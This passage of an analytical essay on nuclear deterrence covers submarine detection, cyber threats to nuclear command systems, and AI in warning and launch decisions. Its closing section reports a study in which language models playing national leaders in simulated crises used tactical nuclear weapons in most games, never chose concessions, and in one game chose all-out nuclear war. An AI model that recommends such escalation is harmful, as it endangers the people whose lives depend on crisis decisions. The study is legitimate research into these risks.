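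Some analysts take the threat more seriously. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* says quantum magnetometers could make it possible to track and target submarines. 19FortyFive reports Chinese claims about a drone-mounted quantum sensor and a method of detecting magnetic traces of a submarine's wake, but judges both to be emerging and unproven.

Fetter and Sankaran consider navigation a more promising use of quantum sensors. A submerged submarine cannot receive satellite navigation signals, so it works out its position from its own movements, and small errors accumulate. Quantum sensors could greatly reduce those errors within 10 to 20 years, which would help submarines stay hidden. Quantum sensing may end up threatening silos more than submarines, because the same sensors could guide a warhead to within a few metres of a silo if the warhead could steer during its final dive.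 The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so a warhead ten times as accurate needs only a thousandth of the explosive power. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that smaller explosions could cut the deaths from an attack on American silos from 1–7 million to 10,000–40,000, and worry that leaders might then be more willing to consider such an attack.

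### Searching an ocean

An American Trident missile with five warheads can fly 10,000 km. A submarine carrying it can therefore reach targets in Russia from anywhere in 296 million square kilometres of sea, about four-fifths of the world's ocean.

Fetter and Sankaran suppose that a drone has a quantum sensor with a reliable range of 5 km, so it sweeps a strip 10 km wide. A drone aircraft flying at 120 km/h would cover 2,880 km a day and scan 28,800 square kilometres. Scanning the whole patrol area once a day would take about 10,000 of these aircraft in the air at all times, which is comparable to the number of airliners in flight at any moment. Underwater drones move at about 12 km/h, so the same task would take 100,000 of them, comparable to the number of ships at sea.

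A daily scan would not be enough for an attack, because a submarine moving at only 10 km/h could be 240 km away by the next scan. Continuous coverage would take nearly four million fixed sensors, since each covers only 79 square kilometres.

The search is easier if the submarines stay in a smaller area. Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, would need to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. The assumptions favour the hunters, which detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms, meet no opposition and know which fifth of the area each target is in. Two hunters moving at 10 km/h together sweep 9,600 square kilometres a day, so they take 63 days to cover one target's 600,000 square kilometres.

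But a moving target can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after *t* days is then roughly

1 − e^(−*t*/63)

and reaching 95% takes about 180 days. The chance of finding all five by then is 77%. After 60 days it is only about 10%. The search would also occupy ten of the roughly 25 attack submarines that the United States had in each ocean in 2022. Stefanick expects a search for American missile submarines to take at least ten times as long, because their patrol areas are at least ten times as large.

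Search time is inversely proportional to detection range, so if the hunters could detect a slow submarine at 100 km instead of 10, they would need about 18 days instead of 180. Digi24's *O tehnologie „potențial revoluționară”* (2026) reports that the Dutch armed forces use a fibre-optic cable, towed behind a ship, that they say can detect targets more than 100 km away. It fits in a 3-metre container and could go on civilian ships. That range would be revolutionary if it applied to a slow missile submarine, but the Chinese estimates for an older towed array suggest that range depends heavily on the target's speed.

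### Watching straits and trailing submarines

A navy can avoid most of the search if the submarine has to pass through a narrow stretch of water. The Miyako Strait is about 250 km wide. Covering it takes 25 seabed arrays if each detects a slow submarine at only 5 km, but two or three if each detects it at 60 km. Fetter and Sankaran think quantum magnetometers could help detect submarines too quiet for sonar in such places. The submarine's owner can jam the sensors or attack their communication links, and Stefanick notes that Russia has developed specialised ways to disrupt Norway's undersea network.

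Trailing means following a submarine after finding it, ideally from the moment it leaves port. American attack submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

Jeremiah's submarines were much quieter than their targets. Passive sonar shows the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the crew has to work out the distance by manoeuvring and noting how the direction changes. To do that for weeks, the trailing submarine must be faster than its target while staying quiet. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. A missile submarine can also lead its follower past its own side's sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

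Underwater drones lack the endurance to trail a submarine throughout its patrol. Chinese naval researchers calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 560 km at 19 km/h, or 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h. It would last about 30 hours at the higher speed and 12 days at the lower, while submarines can stay at sea for months. Drones could trail in relays, but nobody would know in advance where the next handover would take place, so replacements would have to be spread across the area. Stefanick calculates that if drones can signal each other at 10 km, spacing them that far apart over 10 million square kilometres would take 100,000 drones. Longer-lasting batteries would not change that number, because it depends on how far the drones can communicate without the submarine noticing.

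### What AI and uncrewed vehicles add

AI can help most with recognising sounds. In RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal argues that submarine hunters have enough good sensors, but more and messier data than people can sort through. In July 2026 the US Navy tested SensorMAX, a Lockheed Martin system that analyses sound from sonobuoys, the floating sonar sensors that aircraft drop. According to company figures reported in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026), a helicopter crew can monitor eight buoys at once, twice as many as before, and operators can retrain the software on a new sound in under five minutes.

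That helps a crew watching a strait or trying to regain a lost contact. In an ocean-wide search, it helps only to the extent that it increases each sensor's range. If better software increased the range by half, Stefanick's 180-day search would still take 120 days. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that this gain is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

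AI can also combine reports from different sensors into a track of a submarine's movements. As on land, false alarms limit how well this works. Stefanick explains that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program loses its targets even with unlimited computing power. Neural networks still perform worse when the signal is faint compared with the noise. They also need training data, which a country can collect much more easily in its own waters.

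Better autonomy would help underwater drones avoid obstacles and plan a pursuit, but American programmes have struggled with more basic problems. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone, is about five years late, and that the Manta Ray, a long-range drone being developed by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is about a decade from operation. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution attributes the difficulty to physical limits on such drones' range, speed and communications.

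Simpler drones are already in use. *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) describes a US Navy plan to deploy more than 50 ocean gliders, slow underwater drones that collect data for forecasting conditions below the surface. These forecasts should help sonar crews choose where to listen and submarine commanders where to hide.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

*Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warned in 2020 that the task of protecting missile submarines from detection may become "insuperable". More recent versions of the argument do not depend on any one sensor. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that in the 2030s the oceans could become as transparent as radar made the skies. Ships, aircraft and drones would carry many sonar transmitters and receivers, and AI would combine what they detect. Making a submarine quieter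 does not hide it from a sonar pulse, and its crew cannot locate a silent receiver.

China seems to be attempting something like this. Threat Beat's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned network of five layers, from the seabed to space. DW reports that Chinese developers want to link an AI submarine-hunting system to drone swarms and underwater robots. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* says that submarines may struggle to detect small, slow drones. It argues that the US military should assume drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines, though they first need better propulsion and sonar.

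The argument would be much stronger if a sensor could detect a slow, deep submarine at 50 km. Scanning the American patrol area daily would then take about 1,000 drone aircraft instead of 10,000, and a rich country might be able to afford 1,000. No known sensor can reliably detect such a submarine at that range, and combining many short-range sensors helps only where several of them are close to the submarine. Asia Times describes Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also reports the reply of Kaushal and his colleague Edward Black that this would require many connected layers of sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the target's sound.

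An ocean-wide sensor network would be visible long before it worked, giving the submarines' owner time to prepare countermeasures such as decoys, which can be as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. Russia's Surrogat underwater drone, with an advertised range of 1,400 km, can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. The United States is replacing its Ohio-class submarines, probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, with the Columbia class, which should be even harder to detect.

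Geography also helps the submarine's owner, because sensors near home are cheaper to install, power and repair, and they can detect attack submarines that come looking for the missile submarine. Suppose the owner's sensors have a 3% chance each day of detecting an intruding attack submarine, and the intruder has a 1% chance of detecting the missile submarine. The owner then makes the first detection about three times in four, and adding sensors improves those odds.

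Stefanick expects American submarines at sea to remain "essentially invulnerable" for 20 years or more. Sanchez also considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) makes the slightly more cautious claim that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now". The argument that submarines are safe is strongest for those in the open ocean.

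### Why Chinese submarines face a harder problem

American missile submarines sail from port straight into the Atlantic or Pacific and patrol alone. Chinese ones are noisier and must pass through straits where the United States and Japan have sensors. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged China's Jin-class submarines easier to detect than Russian Akula attack submarines, which first entered service in the 1980s. China has since improved its designs, and in 2023 American specialists judged that it was close to building world-class nuclear submarines.

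China therefore appears to keep its missile submarines in bastions, nearby seas that it can defend with mines, aircraft, warships and seabed sensors. The water there is often shallow and noisy, which makes passive sonar less effective. But defending the bastions ties down forces that China might need elsewhere, and American attack submarines have a smaller area to search.

James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol, closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. This tracking would have to begin in peacetime and would occupy attack submarines that the United States would need in a war over Taiwan.

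Such a war could also endanger Chinese missile submarines even if the United States did not decide to hunt them. American forces would be looking for Chinese attack submarines in some of the same waters, and might sink a missile submarine by mistake or convince Beijing that they were trying to destroy its deterrent. David Logan, cited by Stefanick, suggests that the United States may have to limit its operations against Chinese missile submarines to reduce the risk of nuclear use, even if doing so weakens its conventional advantage.

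## Cyber attacks on nuclear command and control

A missile submarine in the open ocean is very hard to find, but it can retaliate only if an order reaches it. Any launcher or bomber that survives a first strike also needs an order to retaliate. An enemy able to block or forge those orders might neutralise weapons it could not find. For this reason, *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) calls the nuclear command system a particularly attractive target.

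### What an intruder could reach and do

Gartzke and Lindsay think an intruder might get into the warning sensors, the command centres, the nuclear forces or the communications that connect them. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds the supply chain, since an enemy could exploit a weakness in a component before the military installs it.

Some intrusions only collect information. A mobile launcher hidden from satellites may still report its position to headquarters, and a spy who can read those reports can locate it. Acton thinks cyber spying might allow a state to monitor a rival's forces continuously, which no practical constellation of high-resolution satellites can do. A state can prevent this by not tracking its forces' positions. Only the people aboard an American missile submarine know where it is during a patrol, and Acton suggests that armies could likewise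 stop tracking their launchers once they disperse.

Other intrusions blind the target. In the 1990s, according to Fetter and Sankaran, a secret Pentagon unit got into Serbia's air defence network through the telephone system and fed it false information. In 2007 Israel reportedly disrupted the link between Syrian radars and their operators' screens, then bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor without losing an aircraft. An attacker could try something similar against a nuclear rival's warning system just before a first strike.

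An intruder could also try to block launch orders, which would lower *c*, the chance that they get through, for the whole arsenal. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful. Nuclear-armed states probably have several overlapping command systems, and given time they could find ways to send orders without electronics. A cyber attack would at best be a "pause button", but even a pause would give an attacker time to destroy more launchers. It would also make the retaliation less coordinated and therefore easier for missile defences to intercept.

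In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) considers attacks that exploit trust in data the most dangerous. Operators know when a missile has destroyed their radar, but they may go on believing its reports after an intruder has altered them. Stuxnet, the virus that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, also sent reassuring readings to the plant's operators. The idea of deceiving a nuclear command system dates from the Cold War, when an East German intelligence officer obtained documents about an American programme called Canopy Wing. Its methods allegedly included using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider warned that the risk of data manipulation grows as surveillance networks come to depend on AI.

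### Why cyber weapons differ from missiles

Unlike a missile, which destroys what it hits, one cyber attack could disable many weapons or communication links at once, because a software flaw may exist in every system that uses the same code. Backup links therefore protect a command system less than they seem to. Suppose an order can travel by four routes, and an attacker has a 30% chance of blocking each. If the routes fail independently, all four fail less than 1% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the routes share a flaw that disables them together, the order fails to arrive about 11% of the time. A fifth route with the same flaw would barely change that figure, but one built from different equipment would cut it to about 3%.

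Schneider argues that the design of the network determines which dangers a state faces. A few central hubs make a command system efficient, but they also give an attacker a target worth hitting early, which she thinks can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation. Networks that are complex or shared with conventional forces make it more likely that a war or an accident will turn nuclear without anyone intending it.

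Cyber weapons are also hard to test. A country can fire a missile at a mock silo, but trying a cyber weapon on a rival's real network may reveal it to the rival, and a simulation is only as good as the attacker's intelligence about that network. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that cyber tools are unlikely to make a preventive first strike much more tempting. A country that had already decided to attack might use them anyway.

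Gartzke and Lindsay think the greatest danger comes from secrecy. Nuclear weapons deter best when everyone can see them. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because knowing about a missile does little to help anyone stop it. But a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the target learns about it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A government that has hacked a rival's command system therefore has trouble using that access as a threat. A threat detailed enough to be believed lets the rival fix the flaw, while one without any detail seems like a bluff.

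Gartzke and Lindsay describe a cyber commitment problem, in which a state that has secretly disabled a nuclear-armed rival's launch orders cannot reveal this without losing its advantage. In a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, the attacker may stand firm because it thinks it is safe, while the rival stands firm because it thinks its weapons still work. They might then fight a war that the rival would have avoided if it had known the truth.

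The outcome depends on whether there is an intrusion and on what the target believes:

| What the target detects | No intrusion took place | An intrusion took place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | The risk of war rises, because the target relies on weapons that may not work |
| An intrusion it cannot fix | The target may give in to a bluff, or fire early | The target may give in, or fire early |
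| An intrusion it fixes | Suspicion grows and the crisis may worsen | Suspicion grows and the crisis may worsen |

Most writers worry that a government will find hackers in its command system and panic. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that this could happen, but note that the discovery could also persuade the government that it is weaker than it thought and should compromise. They worry more about intrusions that go unnoticed. They consider the most dangerous pairing to be a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is likely to succeed in hacking the weak one, which might then go to the brink of war without knowing it had been hacked.

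The argument depends on the attacker trusting its cyber weapon. A government that doubted an untested weapon, or expected it to disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system only briefly, would have almost as much reason to back down as it would without the weapon.

### How well have such attacks worked?

Stuxnet, a virus that attacked an Iranian uranium plant, is the best evidence that hackers can reach a protected nuclear facility. It got in even though Iran had kept the plant's network physically separate from others, a precaution called an air gap. But a uranium plant is much easier to disrupt than a command system with several backups, and the attackers were stronger states that had probed Iran for years.

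In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. One type of missile then failed in most of its launches. Sabotage may have caused some of these failures, but new missiles often fail because of bad design or poor parts, and outsiders cannot tell the causes apart. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles later in 2017, so any sabotage at most delayed the programme.

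Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat is the closest wartime parallel. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used destructive software to make modems in Viasat's network unusable. It hoped to disrupt Ukrainian command, according to Fetter and Sankaran, but Ukraine still defended itself effectively. Hackers have made more than 100 attacks on satellite infrastructure during the war, and none of the others was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran infer that such an attack may work only once, against an opponent who does not expect it. That is less reassuring for nuclear deterrence than for conventional war, because a country launching a first strike would need the cyber attack to work only once.

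The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026, as Trinkunas and Lin note, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

American audits provide better evidence about nuclear forces. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which an outsider could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. In 2018 congressional auditors reported that the Pentagon had found serious cyber weaknesses in several newer weapon systems. Fetter and Sankaran say these included the Columbia-class submarine and the Sentinel missile, the planned replacement for today's silo-based missiles. Auditors of the command system itself wrote in 2015 that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain".

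An enemy may not be able to reach a flaw that an auditor found with the owner's help. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to get into a rival's command system, but emphasises that remote access is difficult in practice. No public evidence shows that anyone has disabled the command system of a nuclear-armed state. This is less reassuring than it would be for other weapons, since both the attacker and the victim would have reason to keep quiet.

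### A wargame with 580 players

Leaders might trust a cyber weapon even if its record does not justify it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) with a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams. They ran it 12 times, online and at sites including universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong rival. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a border region and took control of the region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario rather than playing against each other, and the players then answered questions about their reasons.

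The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. In the first, teams had a cyber weapon that would very probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. In the second, teams learned that the rival had such a weapon. In the third, both sides had one, and in the fourth, neither did.

| Who had the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Teams that used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
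|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both the team and its rival | 38% | 11% |
| Only the rival | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. None of the teams whose rival alone had the cyber weapon fired early, although they should have been the most likely to do so if vulnerability leads to panic. Many of their players (60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second) reported that the threat made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted that their own would work.

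In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with the weapon used it when only they had it, and 92% used it when the rival had it too. More than 30% of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyber attack, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

Players tended to trust their own team's weapon more than they feared the rival's, even though the researchers had described both in almost the same words, with the same warnings about uncertainty. Gartzke and Lindsay's argument depends on this kind of overconfidence.

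Vulnerability did lead some teams to take dangerous precautions. They gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the rival successfully attacked the command system, even if the rival had used no nuclear weapons.

These results rest on few cases. Only 9% of teams, ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. But every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon, which is much harder to explain by chance. If the cyber weapon made no difference and half the teams had it, the probability that all ten would have it is about one in 1,000.

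The setting limits the conclusions more than the numbers do. The researchers deliberately described a near-perfect weapon, which they think would be possible only against a highly centralised command system with few backups. Because there was no live opponent, no team found out that its weapon had failed. Only 16% of players described themselves as nuclear experts. The two countries were equally strong, so the game does not reproduce a crisis between the United States and North Korea, the kind that worries Gartzke and Lindsay most.

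### Spying that looks like an attack

Governments have good reasons to spy on a rival's nuclear forces, such as checking that the rival is not about to launch. Trinkunas and Lin count cyber espionage among the technologies that could improve stability, because it can help a government understand its opponent. But spies and saboteurs get into networks in much the same way. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that a network's operator often cannot tell whether an intruder is collecting information or preparing to attack. A government that finds an intruder in its command system during a crisis may assume that an attack is coming and strike first.

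Acton adds that spying can alarm a victim even when the victim is certain it is only spying. The crew of a camouflaged launcher normally cannot tell whether a satellite has seen through the camouflage. But a government that discovers a spy in its command network knows that at least some of its defences have failed, and may fear that the spy has already passed on the launchers' positions.

A country may also believe it is under attack without any evidence. A good cyber attack leaves few traces, so finding none is not reassuring, and in a crisis officers may blame hackers for a fault caused by an ageing component. Even if the intrusion is real, the victim may blame the wrong country. In 1998 the United States found hackers in its military networks while it was preparing to bomb Iraq. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the hackers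 were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. China, Russia and North Korea all have reason to spy on American nuclear forces, so in a crisis with one of them Washington could easily blame it for an intrusion by another.

Chinese experts worry about these attacks, according to a review by two Chinese scholars that Acton cites. Russian experts disagree with one another. Three of them, including a former general in the missile forces, judged that hackers probably could not reach Russia's command system because it is isolated and well protected. Another influential scholar called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among non-nuclear threats. Even if the three are right, fear of such attacks could be harmful, because governments might respond by removing the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches or by giving launch authority to more officers.

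Acton proposes that heads of government personally approve any cyber operation against another country's nuclear forces, and that nuclear-armed states agree not to carry out such operations at all. Inspectors could not verify compliance, but a country that cheated would risk being caught and hacked in return. He cites a precedent from 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking. American officials judged in 2018 that Chinese hacking had declined since the agreement. But giving up commercial theft in peacetime is easier than giving up a weapon that might stop a nuclear attack. In the wargame's second scenario, more than four-fifths of the teams that had such a weapon used it.

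### Shared satellites and conventional war

An attacker can damage a nuclear command system unintentionally because much of its equipment also serves conventional forces. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement*, a study with Russian and Chinese authors, describes three forms of entanglement: missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases and support, and conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces and their command systems. According to Acton, Britain is the only nuclear-armed state without aircraft or missiles that can carry both kinds of warhead.

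Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, is most concerned about what he calls incidental attacks. In a conventional war, one country might attack a satellite or radar because it helps the enemy's conventional forces, and also damage the enemy's nuclear command system. He thinks the risk is growing because conventional weapons can now reach more of these targets, and because American, Russian and Chinese war plans include attacking them. He adds that the United States relies increasingly on equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and that it cut some of its backups to save money after the Cold War.

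The American satellites that help defend bases in Asia against missiles also warn of a nuclear attack on the United States. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes several ways in which a Chinese attack on these satellites, intended to weaken the missile defences, could lead to nuclear war. American leaders might see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. They might also fear losing the ability to limit the damage from such a strike and act while they still could, which he calls the damage-limitation window. If the United States attacked China's satellites instead, Chinese leaders might fear that they were about to lose their nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States warned that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command system.

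Hypersonic gliders could make this worse. Ground radars detect gliders late, so Russia would probably rely on its infrared satellites to detect conventionally armed American gliders. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war, even if they previously may have had no role in one.

China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007 and India in 2019. Acton reports that Russia and China are developing weapons that can reach the much higher orbits used by the most important warning and communication satellites. The United States has few satellites there, each large and expensive, so an attacker could do serious damage by destroying a handful.

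Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing or backing up these satellites with thousands of small ones in low orbit. With 30,000 satellites like SpaceX's Starlink, about two dozen would be high in the sky above any point on Earth. Low satellites move quickly, so destroying those over one country would open only a temporary gap, and an attacker would have to destroy a large part of the constellation to disable it. SpaceX can launch 60 replacement satellites on one rocket and plans to raise that to 400. The military could rent priority access or build its own constellation, and could add small infrared sensors to the satellites to detect missile launches.

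Large constellations protect better against missiles than against hackers. If thousands of satellites run the same software, one flaw may affect them all. The Viasat attack disabled modems on the ground without damaging any satellites. Relying on commercial constellations would also increase entanglement, since conventional forces already use them, giving an enemy reason to attack them in any war. But losing a few hundred satellites out of 30,000 would do little harm to nuclear command, so a partial attack should cause less alarm than one on a handful of irreplaceable satellites.

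Acton would also like an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude. He thinks such agreements are very difficult under present politics and that countries should start by making their own military planners aware of the danger.

### AI that finds flaws and AI that rules them out

AI can help both attackers and defenders, because a program that finds software flaws can be used to exploit or fix them. By April 2026, the AI company Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos to security researchers, according to Simon Willison's blog. A restriction like this gives defenders only a limited time to find and fix flaws before attackers everywhere have similar tools, because models that anyone can download tend to catch up with the best closed ones. The delay is hard to measure, but it is probably months rather than years.

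AI may also reduce the number of flaws by making it easier to formally verify software, which means proving mathematically that a program cannot behave in a certain way. Ordinary testing tries some inputs and may miss the one an attacker finds, while a proof covers every input within its scope. Such proofs used to be laborious; verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that the work suits AI unusually well, because a small, trusted program checks every step. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the AI tries again.

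AI systems have recently become much better at mathematical proof. According to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, within a year they helped solve several long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and turned prize-winning modern proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can also produce such proofs for software, they could replace patching one flaw after another. Galois works in formal verification, so it has a stake in the idea.

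A proof about a program guarantees only the properties it covers. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error closes off a common way to break into computers, but it does not protect against a stolen password, a dishonest technician or a tampered chip. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a blog post by astrangeattractor, also warns that organisations may not adopt verified software even when it exists.

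Nuclear command systems are often old and cut off from other networks. This should make their owners better than attackers at finding flaws, because an owner can give an AI the software, the manuals and a working copy of the equipment, while an attacker may have none of these. Isolation also keeps out most attackers who rely on AI alone, since crossing an air gap usually takes a person or a compromised supplier.

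Armed forces are slow to change nuclear equipment because a faulty repair could be as dangerous as the original flaw, and there may be nobody left who fully understands the decades-old code. If AI finds a flaw, attackers could therefore exploit it for years, while the tools for finding such flaws improve every few months.

Replacing old equipment does not remove the risk of cyber attack, because new software brings new flaws. In 2017 the United States began a modernisation with more than $77 billion for replacing analogue command equipment with digital systems. It is easier, though, to prove how software will behave if it was designed with such proofs in mind than if it is old code. Schneider and colleagues recommend adding more connections between command centres and relying less on central hubs, so that no single attack could cut off the forces. They expect attackers who doubt that an attack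 will work to be more cautious. A government can announce such improvements without revealing anything useful to an attacker, whereas a government that has hacked a rival has to keep it secret.

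## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

Leaders may turn to AI if they fear that missiles will arrive before they can decide what to do, or that hackers will cut them off from their forces. AI could search sensor data for signs of an attack, advise leaders on how to respond, or launch weapons without waiting for their order.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | How it is most likely to fail |
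|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellite and radar data | A judgement on whether missiles are coming | It misreads an event unlike any in its training data |
| Advice | Intelligence reports, news, a leader's questions | An assessment or a recommended option | Officials trust a bad answer, or an enemy plants false evidence |
| Launch | A warning, or signs that an attack has landed | A launch order | Nobody can stop a mistaken order in time |

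Automated launch is also a good test of the view that stability depends on survivability. Like launch on warning, it protects the ability to retaliate but makes a mistaken launch more likely.

### Sorting warning data

A warning program would look for the heat of rising rockets in satellite data and for missiles in radar data. It could learn from many examples of single launches, because countries often test missiles and put satellites into orbit. American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* that such data could train software to recognise a launch faster than the present system does. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, including one in which the enemy tries to blind the sensors. Developers would have to invent those examples, and the program might fail on an attack they had not imagined.

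The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report it to his superiors as a real attack.

Simple arithmetic supports that caution. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack in a particular week might be 5%, and an alarm that week would be real about 96% of the time. The sensors could show the same thing in both cases, and the difference comes from how likely an attack seemed beforehand, which is a political judgement.

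Soviet intelligence tried to computerise that judgement too. Its VRYAN program assessed the risk of an American first strike, but its users fed it mostly evidence that confirmed their suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite an American intelligence review that linked this bias to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during NATO's Able Archer exercise. An officer who accepted VRYAN's assessment would have had more reason to believe the September alarm.

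Operators may also trust a machine too readily, a problem researchers call automation bias. More accurate software could make this worse, because an officer who has seen a program give the right answer many times has less reason to question its next one.

Lowther and McGiffin propose, as a safeguard, that several algorithms of different designs assess the same data and a person step in whenever they disagree. They would also keep the rule that satellites and radars must both detect an attack. That rule probably gives better protection than the extra algorithms, which may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same records.

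Despite these problems, AI could make warning safer by reducing both false alarms and missed attacks and by giving leaders more time. For example, software that reliably recognised a glider by its heat would make it safer to accept a second satellite detection instead of waiting for radar. The extra time would help only if leaders used it to think. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), AI speeds up decisions and improves warning but also brings new vulnerabilities that could lead to inadvertent escalation.

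### Advice and forged evidence

Leaders form a view of a crisis before any warning of an attack, and AI is more likely to influence them at that stage than at the moment of launch. An AI program could summarise thousands of reports, estimate a rival's intentions and compare possible responses. It could also repeat a forgery, and an enemy can plant the same false story in many sources so that they seem to confirm one another.

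Even a simple forgery can mislead a senior official. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was also a nuclear state. AI can now produce convincing fake text, voices and video, known as deepfakes. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelenskiy appeared to tell his troops to surrender. It was crude, and he denied it the same day. A more convincing fake of a leader announcing an attack might need to go undetected for only ten minutes to affect a decision about whether to launch on warning.

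Deepfakes are unlikely to trigger a launch by themselves, because genuine orders carry authentication codes and a military crew wouldn't fire on the strength of a familiar voice. The greater danger is that a fake makes an attack seem more likely just before a false alarm. By the arithmetic above, raising the estimated chance of an attack from nearly zero to 5% can make an alarm that would otherwise seem probably false look almost certainly real.

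The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time is the hardest of these to guarantee, and someone with two minutes to respond can do little more than accept or reject an assessment.

### Language models in simulated crises

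Researchers have begun to test what language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, recommend in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program replaced some nuclear actions with more extreme ones without telling the opponent that this was unintended.

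In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. A model chose it in one game, and in the other two the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats or attacks.

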